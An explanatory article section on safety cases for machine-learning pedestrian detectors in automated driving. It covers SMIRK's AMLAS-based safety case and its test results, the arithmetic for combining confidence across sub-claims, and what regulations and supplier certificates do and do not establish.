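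They applied this approach to a network that detects pedestrians. In 383 street images from Munich, they covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian and checked how the network's feature maps responded. A feature map is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. Ten of the maps responded to the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases when it was visible, but in only 5% to 25% when it was covered. They concluded that ordinary test scores may not reveal an undue focus on the lower body. The experiment doesn't show how many half-hidden people the network would miss, since a detector can have maps for legs and still recognise a torso. But it gives a developer good reason to test detection of half-hidden people separately. Until someone does, a safety case should record the possible undue focus on the lower body as an open doubt.

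*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* separates uncertainty about the surroundings, in what the sensors observe and inside the technical system from "assurance uncertainty", a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument itself is complete and valid. It also ranks uncertainty by level. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about a measured number. A higher level concerns whether the evidence behind the number is complete, and the level above that concerns whether anybody understands the process that produces the outcomes. A million test images taken at crossings would give a very narrow confidence interval for the miss rate but would not reduce uncertainty at the higher levels.

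The paper recommends combining numerical evidence with qualitative argument and refining both after release. It also reports significant debate over whether a convincing argument is possible for functions as complex as camera-based obstacle detection.

### SMIRK's safety case

Borg and colleagues published a complete argument of this kind, which is rare. They built the safety case for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. AMLAS has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the learned component, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and integrating it into the system. Each stage ends with an argument, and these arguments together form the component's safety case.

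*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) points out that AMLAS assumes the safety requirements given to the component are correct and leaves the evidence for them to the wider safety case. The paper adapts AMLAS to systems that learn by trial and error. Because these systems produce their own training experience, the adapted method uses plans for training, testing and verification instead of fixed data sets.

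SMIRK drives at up to 70 km/h on rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, the YOLO detector checks the camera image for a person. An anomaly detector then rejects objects that look unlike the training data, and a set of simple rules catches absurdities such as flying pedestrians. The developers trained the detector on three simulated people and kept three others for the final verification: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. The results on the verification images were:

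| Measure | Limit in the test report | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

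On its own, the detector exceeded the limit on false detections, partly because it marked pyramids as people. No requirement specifies this behaviour, so it is a small, documented case of unintended functionality. The anomaly detector rejected all the pyramids and other test shapes, which contained the behaviour but did not remove it from the network. Adding the anomaly detector also made missed detections within 50 metres about 18 times as frequent.

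With the anomaly detector in place, every figure in the table is within its limit, and Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. However, the written requirement is success in 99% of five-image sequences, which allows 1% to fail, while the test report applies a limit of 3%. The complete component fails on 2.3%, which is within the report's limit but exceeds the requirement's.

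The other doubt concerns the construction worker. Adding the anomaly detector raised the number of images in which the system missed him from 54 to 2,600, while the number for the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. All the additional misses were within 50 metres. He appears in about a third of the images, so the system missed him in roughly 8% of his close-range images. That is above the 7% limit, although the average is well below it. A plausible cause is that his work clothes resembled nothing in the training data. Borg and colleagues recalculated the limits for children, whom they considered the most troublesome group, and the children passed. Other people can find such problems when a safety case publishes its evidence, but not from a certificate alone.

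In tests of the whole system, SMIRK began to brake at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and never braked for the test shapes. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second. This doesn't violate the top requirement, which specifies when braking must start but doesn't require the car to stop in time. Even if the 25 scenarios were a fair sample of those SMIRK would meet, 25 correct decisions would only rule out failure rates above about 11%, with 95% confidence.

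Borg and colleagues argue that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's narrow conditions and are open about its limits, but they have not shown that the argument carries over to real cars. Every simulated person gave the same radar echo, and every test shape gave a simpler one, so a more realistic radar model might have changed the results. The requirements cover only upright people, and the safety case excludes attacks. The anomaly detector ignores objects closer than 10 metres because it couldn't tell cylinders from people at that range. The team also found industrial partners highly reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest liability. The project therefore largely removed the record of who contributed what, but in a commercial safety case somebody would have to accept responsibility for each claim.

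### Putting a number on the whole argument

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, helps decision-makers judge how confident to be in the main claim of a completed safety case. Its users check whether the argument is logically sound, search for defeaters, judge the remaining doubts and, where possible, express confidence as a probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to a claim that an advanced AI system poses no unacceptable risk of helping cyberattackers, and the arithmetic is the same for a claim about a car.

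Suppose the main claim needs every one of n sub-claims, and c is the confidence in each. There are two simple ways to combine them:

- Product: confidence in the main claim = cⁿ, if the sub-claims are independent.
- Sum of doubts: confidence in the main claim ≥ 1 − n × (1 − c), whether or not they are independent.

Barrett and colleagues found that 95% overall confidence in a fragment with seven components required about 99.3% confidence in each. The split version for the pedestrian detector has five sub-claims, so 95% overall confidence would require about 99% in each. Few developers could justify 99% confidence that their test images represent every street in the operational design domain.

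The same rule explains why more auditing can't fix the compliance version of the argument. Suppose a reviewer is 99% confident that the developer followed the standards and removed any unintended behaviour the required methods revealed, but only 20% confident that those methods would reveal a network's unintended behaviour. Confidence in the main claim can't exceed 20%, even if an audit raises the 99% to 100%.

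Such numbers depend heavily on judgement. Barrett and colleagues propose using a panel of language models to estimate the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce but not necessarily right. They found it hard to put a number on confidence but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case. Their advice on defeaters is more useful in practice. Developers have blind spots about their own systems, so people outside the company should have the explicit task of finding flaws in the argument. The team can then rank the doubts by how likely they are to be true, how much they would weaken the argument and how much work they would take to resolve. Under that ranking, the team would count the test images without crossings early, because the count takes little work and could defeat B3.

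A safety case also has to change with the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional safety cases rely on fixed specifications and stable designs, whereas developers discover much of what a modern AI system can do only after training it. It proposes reusable templates and a safety case that developers update as test results and monitoring data arrive. The paper is mainly about generative AI, and parts of the problem are milder for a pedestrian detector, because developers can test it against human labels and keep its weights fixed. The paper also warns about suppliers who change a model without the system owner's control, which applies directly to a carmaker that buys its detector. B5 should therefore require the supplier to announce every new version, however small the change.

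### What authorities and certificates infer

Barrett and colleagues describe an "indirect" way to support a probability, in which the developer shows that it followed a standard that defines the relevant probabilities. ISO 26262 allows this method only for random hardware failures, so compliance gives no failure rate for the program that runs the network, let alone for the weights.

Authorities use the standards in different ways. The UN requires assessors of automated lane keeping to know ISO 21448 but leaves the verdict on the vehicle to them. The German regulation accepts compliance as a state-of-the-art safety assessment. This is closer to the compliance version, but the conclusion concerns the quality of the assessment, not the absence of unintended functionality. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, combines a review of the manufacturer's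 safety concept, an audit of its safety management, and tests. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which do not require compliance with ISO 26262.

Carmakers also rely on certificates from their suppliers. ISO writes standards but doesn't certify anybody, so other organisations issue these certificates. A certificate's value for a safety case depends on what the certifier examined.

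| Subject of the certificate | What it can support in the split version | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A development process under ISO 26262 | The supplier has suitable procedures for B1 | Whether this project followed them |
| A chip | The hardware controls its own faults as specified (B1) | What any network running on it has learned |
| An operating system | Programs run on time and don't interfere with one another (B1) | The same |
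| A development process under ISO/PAS 8800 | The supplier has procedures for data, training and testing (B3) | Whether this network has a shortcut |
| A particular trained model | The tested version met stated requirements under stated conditions (B3) | Other conditions, later versions and behaviour that nobody tested |

Suppliers often develop chips and operating systems without knowing which car will use them. ISO 26262 permits this if they write down their assumptions about the car, which the carmaker must then confirm. A chip with an ASIL D certificate can therefore still be unsafe in a car that ignores its fault signals. The chip will also run a detector that relies on zebra stripes as reliably as one that doesn't, so its certificate can't rule out that reliance.

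Before relying on a certificate for a trained model, a carmaker should find out which weights the certifier examined and which operating conditions and groups of pedestrians the tests covered. If the supplier has retrained the model since certification, the certificate does not cover the version in the car.
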